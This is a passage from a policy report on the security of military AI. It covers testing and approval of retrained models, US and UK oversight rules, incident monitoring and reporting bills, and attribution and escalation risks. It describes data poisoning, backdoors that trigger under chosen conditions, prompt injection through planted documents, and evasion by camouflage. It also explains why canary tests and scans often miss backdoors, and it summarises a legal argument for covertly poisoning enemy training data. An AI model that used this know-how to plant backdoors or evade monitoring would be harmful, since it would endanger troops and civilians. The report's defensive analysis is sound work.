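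In practice, results for one combination partly predict results for similar ones. A model that recognises tanks in sun and rain will probably also recognise them under cloud. This inference is less reliable in war, because the enemy will look for a combination that fails and use it repeatedly. Simulation can provide thousands of cheap trials, but only for conditions that testers have thought to include.

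Frequent updates are also a problem because retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways that earlier tests did not cover. Suppose a new version corrects 30 errors in a set of 1,000 test images but makes 20 new ones. Its accuracy rises by one percentage point, but if all 20 new errors involve tanks in snow, the new version is worse for a unit in the Arctic. Testers should therefore compare the two versions' results on each image as well as their total scores.

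### When retraining should require fresh approval

The Tailoring Guide leaves this decision to the authorising official. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation, but a change in the system's level of risk should require one. The guide describes a model as an algorithm and a dataset, so retraining on new data arguably produces a new model each time. Full approval for every version would be unworkable if it took close to the 18 months that Cameron Stanley described. But if retrained versions needed no approval, an attacker who reached the training data could bypass every earlier test.

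The guide advises organisations to define the conditions for retraining before a system enters service. They could also decide then which changes need fresh approval. The table sets out one possible way to make that decision, based on how much of the earlier evidence is still valid.

| Change | Earlier evidence that still holds | Suggested approval |
|---|---|---|
| New images from an approved source, for the same task | Most checks on suppliers and on the host system | Automated tests and an image-by-image comparison, with the results sent to the official |
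| New data supplier, labelling firm or pre-trained model | Checks on the host system | New assessment of the model, including a backdoor scan, and a decision by the official |
| New sensor, type of target, region or degree of autonomy | Some security checks, but little about performance | Fresh authorisation and a new operational test |
| New tools or network connections for an agent | Little about the harm a hijacked agent could do | Fresh authorisation and a red-team test |
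| Urgent retraining against an enemy's new trick | Checks on the host system | Conditional authorisation that expires unless full tests follow |

Even routine retraining carries some risk, because poisoned images can come from an approved source and many small changes can add up to a large one. A full reassessment after a fixed number of updates would limit both problems. Units should also keep the previous version so that they can return to it quickly. The guide notes that this is easier with containers, which package a model with the software it needs.

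### Britain's rules and its shortage of experts

Britain's main policy, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers performance and safety as well as security. It treats a system as dependable if users can rely on it to work safely, securely and correctly in a given context. It is a directive, so new projects must follow it from the start. Owners of older AI should comply as far as possible and manage the risk of any exceptions, which gives the policy a wider scope than the American guide.

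When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI, it must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker designed for and those of military use. It must then test how much performance drops in military use, with particular attention to deliberate attacks. For a civilian drone, this might mean tests with smoke, camouflage and decoys.

JSP 936 has no scale of dependability. The people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate, and they need more confidence in systems that users rely on more heavily. The policy exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot if their output carries little risk. The EchoLeak flaw shows a weakness in this exemption, because the danger came from what Copilot could read and send rather than from the quality of its writing. The ministry's other security rules still apply to exempt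 tools.

To put the policy into practice, 17 commands and other defence organisations have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers make sure their organisation has suitable processes, training and ways to escalate concerns. They also submit a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. They do not build, test or certify AI systems. Local managers deal with most risks, but novel, contentious or high-risk uses may need approval from very senior officials or ministers.

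The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the officers' statements and describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". The most significant problem across the statements is a shortage of suitably qualified staff. Some technical experts support the senior officers on top of their own main jobs. The ministry is still turning its general policy into guidance for specific uses, and its organisations say they urgently need more consistent contract terms.

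The report is unusually frank for a self-assessment, but it does not give the number of systems the ministry has tested, delayed or rejected. This makes it hard to check the report's conclusion that governance matches the level of AI activity. Britain has made it clearer who is responsible for AI in each organisation, but has not shown that those people have access to enough testers.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

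In May 2025, the United States sharply cut its large independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E oversees the armed services' tests and reports on whether new weapons work before troops receive them. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the cuts by citing a review that had found redundant and non-essential functions, which he said made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly.

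The order reduced the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025. A defence official told reporters that 94 people, 82 of them civilians, had worked there before the order, so many of the 126 posts were apparently vacant. The cut in working staff was therefore smaller than the cut in authorised posts, but still large.

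Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes overseen by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so not every removal means lost scrutiny. But the remaining staff told auditors that they each had more programmes, often outside their field, and that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which matters for AI systems that depend on sensors and radio links. Staff also warned that the services could use fast-track procurement to avoid tests required by law. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the main fast track.

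GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the changes reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests. It warns that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but identifies no case of this happening.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of US weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). This is a reasonable concern about new reports, but foreign intelligence services have had years to copy the old ones. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross object that public reports help ensure the Pentagon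 fixes critical faults. The law also requires DOT&E to publish these reports.

Congress has made it harder to cut the red teams that support operational tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1507 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to send Congress a certification before eliminating them. *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025), the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the final bill, adds that the rule also covers consolidating or reducing teams certified by the NSA. The Secretary must justify any such change with an analysis of its costs and its effects on staff and operations. Section 904 gives DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program similar protection until 30 September 2027. These provisions slow cuts and make them easier for Congress to see, but do not forbid them. They also cannot keep experienced testers from leaving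 or give a red team the skills to attack an AI model.

### The 2027 framework and its 500-user threshold

The Pentagon is due to have a common standard for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team led by the chief digital and AI officer to write it, with rules on performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security. The Pentagon must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. It may use assessments by other federal agencies, which should avoid some duplicate work.

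To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the Pentagon each year. It must also support military activities or other Pentagon functions, and either affect a high-impact information system or be able to cause serious harm if an attacker compromises it. Systems used only for research, development or testing do not count. Maven and GenAI.mil easily pass the 500-user threshold. A recognition model used by 60 drone operators would not, even if the drone carried a weapon.

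The number of users is a poor measure of danger in such cases. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. Section 1533 calls for the team to match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so the Pentagon could choose to assess smaller systems too. A firmer solution would be to count any system that helps to select targets or control weapons as major, however many users it has.

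Basumallik and colleagues also question the timetable, because developers release new frontier models many times a year. The first compulsory assessments may cover models that suppliers have already replaced. But a framework of test methods, unlike a list of approved models, could remain useful for later versions.

Staffing may be a greater obstacle. The chief digital and AI officer's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026), which summarises press accounts of an October audit. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete. The section 1533 team can draw on people from across the Pentagon, but the office that leads it is already behind on related work.

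### Faster approval or more testing

Supporters of faster approval emphasise the risks of waiting. Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", and argued in his January 2026 AI strategy that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Delay also helps an enemy who has learned to deceive the current model. Congress accepts part of this argument. Section 1521 of the same NDAA requires deadlines for authorisations, particularly for cloud-hosted systems, and a way to appeal when a decision stalls.

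Without more testing, troops may be the first to discover a fault. The red teams' success against approved systems shows that paperwork alone is not enough. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a spending watchdog, told Military Times that cutting the test office would cost more than it saved. He gave no estimate, but the claim is plausible because a fault usually costs more to fix after the Pentagon has bought hundreds of copies.

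Whether another round of tests is worthwhile depends on the system:

> Keep testing if p × d × H > C

Here p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, d is the chance that the extra tests would find it, H is the harm if the fault reaches troops, and C is the harm caused by waiting. For a routine update to an unarmed drone whose crew can quickly restore the old version, H is fairly small, so a long delay is hard to justify. For a new weapon that can fire without a person's approval, H may be many deaths, so even a small chance of finding a fault can justify more tests. For a well-hidden backdoor, d is close to zero in ordinary tests no matter how long they last, so the time is better spent checking data and suppliers.

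Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and an official under pressure can choose figures that support either answer. Writing down the estimates would at least let someone outside the programme challenge them.

Cutting DOT&E may also fail to speed up authorisations, because authorising officials issue them, not DOT&E. If paperwork causes the delay, automation and more assessors would help more. A shortage of testers could lengthen the wait, as programmes queue for the same few red teams and test ranges. A subcommittee draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, published by the House Armed Services Committee, would create a national inventory of test facilities and allow regional test hubs. These could help programmes find a test site sooner, but testing would still require people who know how to attack an AI model.

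## Recognising, reporting and recovering from attacks

Testing before approval misses some faults, and an enemy can invent new attacks afterwards, so the units that use a model have to keep checking it. They need to notice when its output goes wrong, judge whether an enemy is responsible, and continue the mission while engineers make repairs. This judgement is more dangerous for governments, because a state that mistakes a software fault for an attack may retaliate against an innocent country.

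### Monitoring a model in service

Every other check depends on good logs. The reconnaissance drone could record its model version, a sample of its images, the label and confidence for each, and any correction by the operator. A staff assistant should also log the documents it retrieves and the commands it issues. A drone with little storage should keep a random sample of images as well as those with low confidence scores, because a backdoor can produce wrong labels with high confidence. Intruders often try to erase their traces, so each system should copy its log to a separate machine that accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones.

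Engineers can also watch for shifts in the input data. One simple measure, which banks use to monitor credit models, sorts the inputs into groups and compares their shares:

> shift = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of training images in group i, and aᵢ is the share of recent images. Suppose 50% of the training images were dark, 30% medium and 20% bright, and after a snowfall the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The shift is 0.55, well above the 0.25 that engineers commonly treat as large. The model may now be unreliable even though no one has attacked it. An attack using a single truck with deceptive paint would hardly change the figure.

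In a canary test, the unit regularly gives the model inputs with known answers. If tampering makes the model answer 1% of such inputs differently, 200 canaries have about an 87% chance of detecting the change (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), though like ordinary tests they usually miss backdoors. A hash detects a replaced file more easily, but canaries can also detect a failing processor or a fault in the camera software. They also work on a language model hosted in a supplier's data centre, where the customer cannot inspect the weights. For a staff assistant, a canary might be a fake document containing a unique number that should never appear in an outgoing message.

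A unit can check the scene itself by comparing independent sensors. Suppose the drone's camera and a radar normally disagree about 4% of vehicles. Among 200 vehicles in one valley, the unit would expect about eight disagreements. If the errors are independent, the probability of finding 20 or more by chance is less than one in 1,000. If the unit finds 20, something about that valley is probably different, but the unit cannot tell from the count which sensor is wrong or why.

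### Why an attack looks like an ordinary fault

Attackers often exploit weaknesses that weather, dust and unfamiliar terrain also expose, so an attack and an ordinary failure can have identical symptoms. The entries in this table are inferences from how the attacks work.

| What the unit notices | Ordinary cause | Hostile cause | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles in one area | Snow, dust, a dirty lens | Paint, netting or decoys | A second sensor; close photographs of the vehicles |
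| Errors that start after an update | Careless retraining; a compression fault | Tampering or poisoned data | Signatures; the old version's answers on the same images |
| One vehicle type repeatedly mislabelled | Too few training images | Targeted poisoning | The source and labeller of those images |
| A false statement from a staff assistant | Hallucination | A planted document or hidden instruction | The documents and commands in the log |
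| Slow answers | Heavy use; failing hardware | Energy-latency attack | The length and origin of recent inputs |

Most of this evidence exists only if someone arranged beforehand to keep it. Without it, the cause may stay unknown, as it has for outsiders in the case of the Chinese merchant ship.

### How often an alert is a real attack

Attack alerts have the same false-alarm problem as backdoor scans, because ordinary faults are far more common than attacks. Suppose 1% of a system's anomalies are attacks, and a detector flags 90% of the attacks and 5% of the ordinary faults. The chance that an alert is a real attack is then:

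> P(attack | alert) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

Among 10,000 anomalies, 100 would be attacks and 9,900 would be ordinary faults. The detector would flag 90 of the attacks, miss the other ten, and wrongly flag 495 of the faults. Analysts would receive 585 alerts, of which more than five in six would be false.

Reducing false alarms increases the share of alerts that are real attacks much more than catching more attacks does. Detecting all 100 attacks would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. Applying a second check of the same quality to only the 585 alerts would leave 81 attacks and about 25 faults, raising the share to 77%. As with combined sensors, this works only if the two checks make independent errors.

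The 1% is an assumption, and the true share of anomalies that are attacks depends on the situation. If it were 20%, as it might be at the start of an enemy offensive, the original detector's alerts would be right 82% of the time. A unit should therefore take the same alert more seriously in war than in a quiet month. An enemy can exploit this by causing many harmless anomalies in peacetime until operators learn to ignore them.

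### From first alert to a repaired model

When an alert has a 15% chance of being real, a unit cannot practically ground its drones every time. It can still take minor, reversible steps immediately and save more disruptive ones for alerts that a second check does not rule out.

The unit first isolates the suspect model. For the drone, this means stopping the model's labels from reaching the targeting system while the camera keeps running. For an agent, it means withdrawing permission to send messages or change data, and cancelling any passwords the agent holds. The unit leaves the computer on, because switching it off would erase the working memory, which may contain the only copy of the attacker's instructions.

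The mission then moves to a fallback. Operators can identify vehicles by eye, or use a simpler program that only detects movement and leaves the labelling to people. Planners can search the original documents by keyword. The fallback needs to work without the suspect component, so a second model trained on the same poisoned images is a poor choice.

Before engineers restore anything, they should copy the model file, recent inputs, logs and settings to a protected store, and record a hash of each. Restoring a clean version first may overwrite the evidence. The copies can help to find the cause and, if another state is responsible, to persuade allies of that. In an urgent case, a drone unit may have time to save only the log and the storage from one failed drone.

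Choosing a trusted version can be difficult. If investigators discover in September that a labeller has taken bribes since March, every version trained after March is suspect, including the one that passed its tests in June. The bill of materials shows how far back to go. The older version may not recognise vehicles that the enemy has introduced since it was trained, so operators need to know which capabilities they have lost.

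Retraining comes last, after investigators have found the cause. If the data were bad, engineers remove them and retrain the model from a clean starting point. If the enemy used a new paint scheme, they add pictures of it to the training data. Saltini points out that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance, and that fixing one weakness may make another worse. The repaired model therefore needs tests on ordinary vehicles as well as the ones that caused the failure.

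A unit also has to trace how it has used the bad output. Engineers can replace a model in an hour, but a false intelligence report may by then appear in a dozen other documents. Everyone who received the report needs a correction, starting with anyone using it to plan a strike.

### What a fallback costs

People lose skills they do not practise. If a unit's 60 drone operators each spend one day a month identifying vehicles without the model, this takes 720 working days a year, roughly the time of three full-time staff. The unit also has to maintain older sensors and spare radios, and keep printed maps up to date.

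Even a well-trained unit will be slower without AI. If a model screens 6,000 images an hour and an analyst can screen 200, replacing the model would take 30 analysts. Few headquarters keep that many in reserve, so a realistic plan specifies which areas will go unwatched and which strikes will wait. A commander used to Maven's pace may find these gaps and delays hard to accept. But without such a plan, the pressure to keep using a suspect model will be strongest in the middle of a battle.

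A bill in Congress would make such plans a condition of approval for the riskiest systems. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, covers AI that supports lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and some cyber operations, among other uses. Before such a system could enter operations, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had fallback procedures, adequate logs and continuous monitoring. The bill calls for suitable training but would not require units to practise the fallback procedures regularly.

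### A reporting programme for the whole Pentagon

A unit that sees one odd failure will usually treat it as a fault. If 40 units each report one, an analyst who reads all the reports may notice that every failure involved the same pre-trained model. Section 1501 of the House's NDAA for fiscal year 2027 would create a central programme to collect such reports (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, May draft).

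The draft's definition of an AI incident includes unintended harm, operation outside approved limits and a serious loss of performance in realistic conditions. It also includes near misses, in which an AI system could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The Chinese ship episode would probably qualify, even though the boarding never happened. The programme would also collect reports of weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

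An official chosen by the Secretary of Defense would sort each report by whether it needed a response locally, from the programme responsible for the system, or across the whole department. For the most serious group, the Pentagon would need a written correction plan and proof that any fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. The section has no exception for combat, so, read strictly, it could force commanders to stop using a system such as Maven during a war. That risk would give the official a strong reason to put fewer incidents in the most serious group.

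Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report problems in good faith without punishment. This matters most for a junior analyst who has pasted the wrong document into a chatbot and may be the only person who knows. However, the protection rules out only punishment "on the basis of that report alone". *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, warns that this may offer contractors less security than they hope.

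The same alert describes the programme as the first of its kind in the federal government and calls its definitions extremely broad. The draft does not define "harm" or make clear who would have to report, and it calls for "prompt" reporting without giving a number of hours. Some guidance may come from NIST, which is considering updates to its existing guidelines and new recommendations on AI incidents, as President Trump's AI Action Plan requires. Until common definitions exist, one unit could describe an attack as a cyber intrusion while another describes the same attack as a software bug, and the central office might never connect the two reports.

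### Deadlines for the largest suppliers

The Pentagon cannot log what happens inside a supplier's laboratory. S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, is meant to fill that gap. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026. It grew out of the notification rules in Gillibrand's June bill, which explicitly counted the poisoning of training data, document stores and system instructions as incidents.

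According to The Vanguard USA (2026), S. 5601 would apply to companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It would cover only those that have spent $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or that use a model from a company that has. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

Under the bill described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), a supplier would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident such as the theft of model weights. It would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, starting when it discovered that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that its earlier information on security practices, access to weights and past incidents was still accurate and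 complete.

| | Section 1501 | S. 5601 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of reports | Pentagon staff and their contractors | The largest AI suppliers |
| Subject | Harm, near misses, poor performance, weaknesses | Security practices, theft, sabotage, weaknesses, worrying model behaviour |
| Timing | "Prompt" | 72 hours, seven days or 90 days, depending on the subject |
| Information for Congress | Yearly report, 2027–2031 | Notice within seven days of the Pentagon receiving a 72-hour report; a general report within a year |
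| Status on 5 December 2026 | In the House-passed NDAA; not law | In a Senate committee; not law |

The 72-hour rule has the clearest military value. An enemy with stolen weights can start practising how to deceive the model immediately, and the Pentagon can begin replacing the model only once it hears of the theft. The seven-day rule is weaker because the supplier decides when a problem becomes material. A company could investigate a suspected backdoor for two months and still meet the deadline. A second deadline that runs from the first suspicion could close this gap.

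Company size is only a rough guide to danger here as well. S. 5601 would not cover a small firm that labels images for the reconnaissance drone unless the firm won far larger contracts. Its staff could report a problem under Section 1501, but it is unclear whether they would have to.

### Where the bills stand

The House passed its NDAA by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but a Senate vote to begin debate on its own version had failed eight days earlier. The House bill kept the AI reporting programme, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. GovInfo's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the official record of the bill, lists the section of law that the programme would create. The programme's wording may have changed since the May draft.

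Huber (2026) noted in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* that Congress was still negotiating a final text on 28 November. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* describes disputes in early December over military cooperation with Israel, which are unrelated to AI but could delay the whole bill. Negotiators could keep section 1501, rewrite it or drop it. The Senate's version takes a different approach to the same problem. According to PolicyRisk, it would put a senior official in charge of adversarial AI by 1 March 2027 and establish a wider oversight system by January 2028.

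S. 5601 has been with the Senate Armed Services Committee since its introduction. If Congress does not pass it or add it to another bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A third law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, gives companies legal protection when they voluntarily share details of cyber threats with each other and the government. MeriTalk reports that the Act expires on 11 December 2026 and that the House NDAA would extend it through 2035. Without this protection, a supplier's lawyers might advise it to report only what is legally required, and neither new reporting duty is in force yet.

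### Visibility, burden and secrecy

Industry's main objection is that broad duties could slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Wiley alert suggests that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models if every weakness becomes reportable. That would be a loss, because early trials with troops expose problems that laboratory tests miss. The sponsors of S. 5601 answer that the risk lies in buying powerful AI without safeguards. Banks emphasises theft by foreign adversaries and insiders, while Gillibrand warns of "catastrophic consequences" for national security.

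The reporting burden looks small for the companies that S. 5601 covers. A firm that spends over $1 billion on AI research can afford a team to write security reports, and it would need to investigate a theft of weights anyway. Section 1501 could be harder on the Pentagon, which may receive thousands of reports about routine software faults. The base-rate example suggests that most suspected attacks will turn out to be ordinary errors. Those reports can still help improve reliability if the office has enough staff to read them.

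A voluntary scheme would avoid most of the burden. In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Representative Jackson of Texas proposed that the Pentagon publish non-binding advice for contractors on insider threats. The advice would reach small contractors that S. 5601 leaves out, but the Pentagon would not find out about stolen models just by publishing it.

Secrecy is the harder problem. A complete register of unrepaired weaknesses in US military AI would be highly valuable to foreign spies. The Pentagon could reduce the danger by splitting the register, so that an analyst could learn that three systems share a flaw without seeing how to exploit it. Section 1501 would require procedures to protect sensitive and classified information and allow a classified annex to the yearly report. The public part would still include the number of incidents and the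 main trends, which Congress and outsiders could use to judge whether the problem is growing.

### When states blame each other

Foreign governments may draw their own conclusions from those trends. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (29 September 2026), a RAND Europe study for Britain's Foreign Office, analyses five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces or critical national infrastructure. It examines how they might affect strategic stability, meaning how far rival states can avoid being drawn into war or escalation. Such scenarios can show how a crisis might develop, but not how likely it is.

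The first harm in RAND's findings is lost credibility. If adversaries or allies believe that British military AI is vulnerable, they may doubt Britain's ability to defend itself or them. Because the belief alone can cause this doubt, an enemy might need only a public demonstration against one drone, or even a convincing rumour. This gives governments a reason to hide incidents, although allies who discover a hidden failure may trust them even less.

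The study also finds that adversarial AI may favour the attacker. The experiments on poisoning and prompt injection support this better than the camouflage field trials do.

Attribution is difficult because investigators have to decide both whether a failure was an attack and who carried it out. Suppose an alert has survived a second check, so there is a 77% chance that it reflects a real attack, and investigators are 70% sure that, if so, a particular state was responsible. The chance that this state attacked is only 54% (0.77 × 0.70), a weak basis for retaliation. RAND adds that cheaper tools allow non-state groups to mount attacks, which lengthens the list of suspects. Poisoned data make attribution harder still, because the person who planted them may have left the labelling firm years before the model failed.

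The gravest finding is that a state could mistake an attack on its conventional defence AI for the first step of a nuclear attack. Some command, control and communications systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If a state poisons an AI model that sorts satellite warnings for conventional missile defence, it may unintentionally blind part of its rival's nuclear warning system.

AI can also raise the danger when it works as intended. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that AI outside nuclear weapon systems may shorten decision time in a crisis, and that opaque recommendations may bias leaders towards acting. Autonomous systems that can find or strike nuclear forces may also make a state doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike. An attack on military AI would add false information to already rushed decisions. Vincent mentions research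 in which AI models acting as military decision-makers favoured rapid escalation under time pressure.

RAND recommends that governments treat attacks on AI as a risk to strategic stability as well as a technical problem. It calls for stronger systems with fallback options, reviews after serious incidents, broader expertise, and more information sharing with allies. It also recommends putting the subject on the agenda of international AI forums and establishing clear red lines and communication channels with adversaries.

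Communication channels look like the most useful of these measures in a crisis, because a state can use one before it knows what has happened. It can ask whether a rival caused a failure and explain that it has moved to manual control. The rival may lie, but the exchange gives the state more time. Red lines are harder to enforce, because a government that cannot tell an attack from a fault does not know whether a line has been crossed. A narrow rule against interfering with nuclear command would be clearer, but both sides would need to know which of their shared systems it covered, and neither will want to publish a list.

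### The case for poisoning an enemy's data

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should exploit the same weaknesses by secretly corrupting the training data of its adversaries' military AI. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti considers recruiting an engineer inside the enemy's programme the most effective method, but also the riskiest. He also favours gradual distortions, and backdoors that activate only under chosen conditions.

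Poisoning data takes little effort compared with detecting it. Even the suspicion of poisoning could make an enemy distrust its own models and return to slower human methods. Conti accepts that poisoned data would make misidentification more likely but would not guarantee it. The attacker could rarely test the enemy's finished model, and the enemy might retrain it on different data.

His legal case rests mainly on Title 50, the part of US law that covers covert action. The president must approve each operation in a formal finding and notify Congress. Military intelligence agencies could support the work, as the armed forces supported the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden. The comparison is imperfect because the raid ended in one night, while a backdoor may remain in a model for years and could pass to its successors. Title 50 also determines only who may authorise an operation under American law.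 States disagree on whether interfering with another country's military computers in peacetime violates its sovereignty.

Conti proposes that planners of poisoning attacks voluntarily apply the principles of the law of war, even before any fighting. They would target only military models, weigh the risk to civilians and require a concrete military advantage. These limits are difficult to guarantee once a model is poisoned, because the attacker cannot predict all its errors. A model that mislabels American tanks may also mislabel other vehicles.

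The choice of false label also matters, because if poisoned enemy drones mistake tanks for buses, the enemy may learn to distrust the label and start firing at buses. The law of war permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys, but forbids killing an enemy by feigning civilian status. Poisoning a model so that it classifies a tank as civilian comes close to breaking that rule. Training the model to overlook the tank would be less legally problematic, but could still cause unpredictable errors.

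Conti acknowledges that adversaries could retaliate in kind, and that the United States is particularly exposed because it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. Adversaries might also keep using a damaged system and blame the United States when the system kills civilians. Poisoned public data could also affect American and allied models, which is a strong reason to keep any operation away from shared datasets.

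Conti disagrees most sharply with RAND about uncertainty. He counts "increasing the risk of operational miscalculation" among the benefits and values methods that are hard for the enemy to trace. RAND treats miscalculation and uncertain attribution as dangers to both sides. Conti's argument has some force in open war, where confusing an enemy's reconnaissance drones is a recognisable form of deception. In peacetime, a planted backdoor could cause a failure during an unrelated crisis, and the country that planted it may not know that its own operation is responsible. If the poisoned model also feeds nuclear warning systems, the possible harm far outweighs the advantage of hiding some vehicles.

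## Laws and contract requirements

A government can retaliate only against an attacker it can identify, so it also needs systems that are harder to attack. Private companies build most of these systems and have less reason than the armed forces to spend money on security.

### Why suppliers spend too little on security

The maker of the reconnaissance drone could have two people label every training image separately and pay a laboratory to scan the model for backdoors. Whether that is worth the money depends on whose losses count:

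> The supplier gains if r × S > c
>
> The country gains if r × (S + M) > c

Here c is the cost of the extra checks, r is the reduction in the probability of a successful attack, and S and M are the losses such an attack would cause the supplier and the military. Suppose the checks cost $500,000 and cut the probability by five percentage points, and a successful attack would cost the supplier $2 million in sales and the military $50 million in equipment and failed missions. On average, the checks would save the country $2.6 million but the supplier only $100,000, so a supplier that considers only its own finances would not pay for them.

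The armed force could offer to pay for label checks, but it would struggle to tell whether a maker had done them. Two models with the same test score look alike to a buyer, even if only one maker checked its labels. The maker that did the checks has higher costs and may lose the contract on price. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars as his example.

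Once units have trained on one product and connected it to their other software, they are slow to change, so a supplier may gain more from delivering six months early than from spending six months on checks. Officials who run purchasing programmes also have a reason to favour speed, because they get credit for delivery and may have moved to another post by the time a fault appears. A law may therefore have to bind the buyer as well as the seller.

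A written requirement is not enough unless someone checks that it is met. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive but not secret material, such as some engineering drawings) to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that companies did not apply them consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

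### Section 1512: a policy for the whole Pentagon

The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, covers the Pentagon's own practices in section 1512 and its suppliers in section 1513. Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for all the Pentagon's AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must cover a system's whole life, draw on industry frameworks, set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and require staff training.

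The section lists seven threats: malicious code hidden in a model file, tampering with a model, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's restrictions) and supply chain attacks. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention evasion attacks, such as painting a tank to fool a camera, so a policy could address every listed threat without covering them. Data poisoning is also not named, though it fits under supply chain attacks.

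The section also requires the Secretary to review the Pentagon's current practices and report to the two Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps, assess commercial tools that protect models while they run, and specify what further money or legal powers the Pentagon needs. It must also cover AI software that staff use without authorisation, which is sensible because staff who find the official tools slow have a reason to paste their work into a commercial chatbot. The section sets no penalty for missing either date and does not require the Pentagon to publish anything.

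### Section 1513: security terms in contracts

Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework covers insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, theft and accidental exposure, along with monitoring and incident reporting (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). It applies to training data, source code, development methods and evaluation software as well as model weights.

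The framework has to be risk-based, so protection should match the harm that theft or tampering would do. Contractors would have to give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks the government uses for intelligence and military command. A small recognition model for one type of drone would presumably face lighter rules.

The Secretary must then make these practices a contract requirement by amending the Pentagon's purchasing rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or DFARS) or taking similar action. The requirements must fit the work each company does, as far as practicable. For example, a firm that only hosts a model should not have to follow rules written for the firm that trained it.

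Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of reducing security risks, and to make the trade-offs transparent. This comparison will tend to favour fewer rules, because suppliers can document what they spend on security but nobody can count the attacks it prevents. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to lean towards speed, and want Congress to check that it seriously considers risks such as tampering in its analysis.

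Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) points out that the framework has no deadline. The Secretary only had to send Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026.

### What the Pentagon had issued by December 2026

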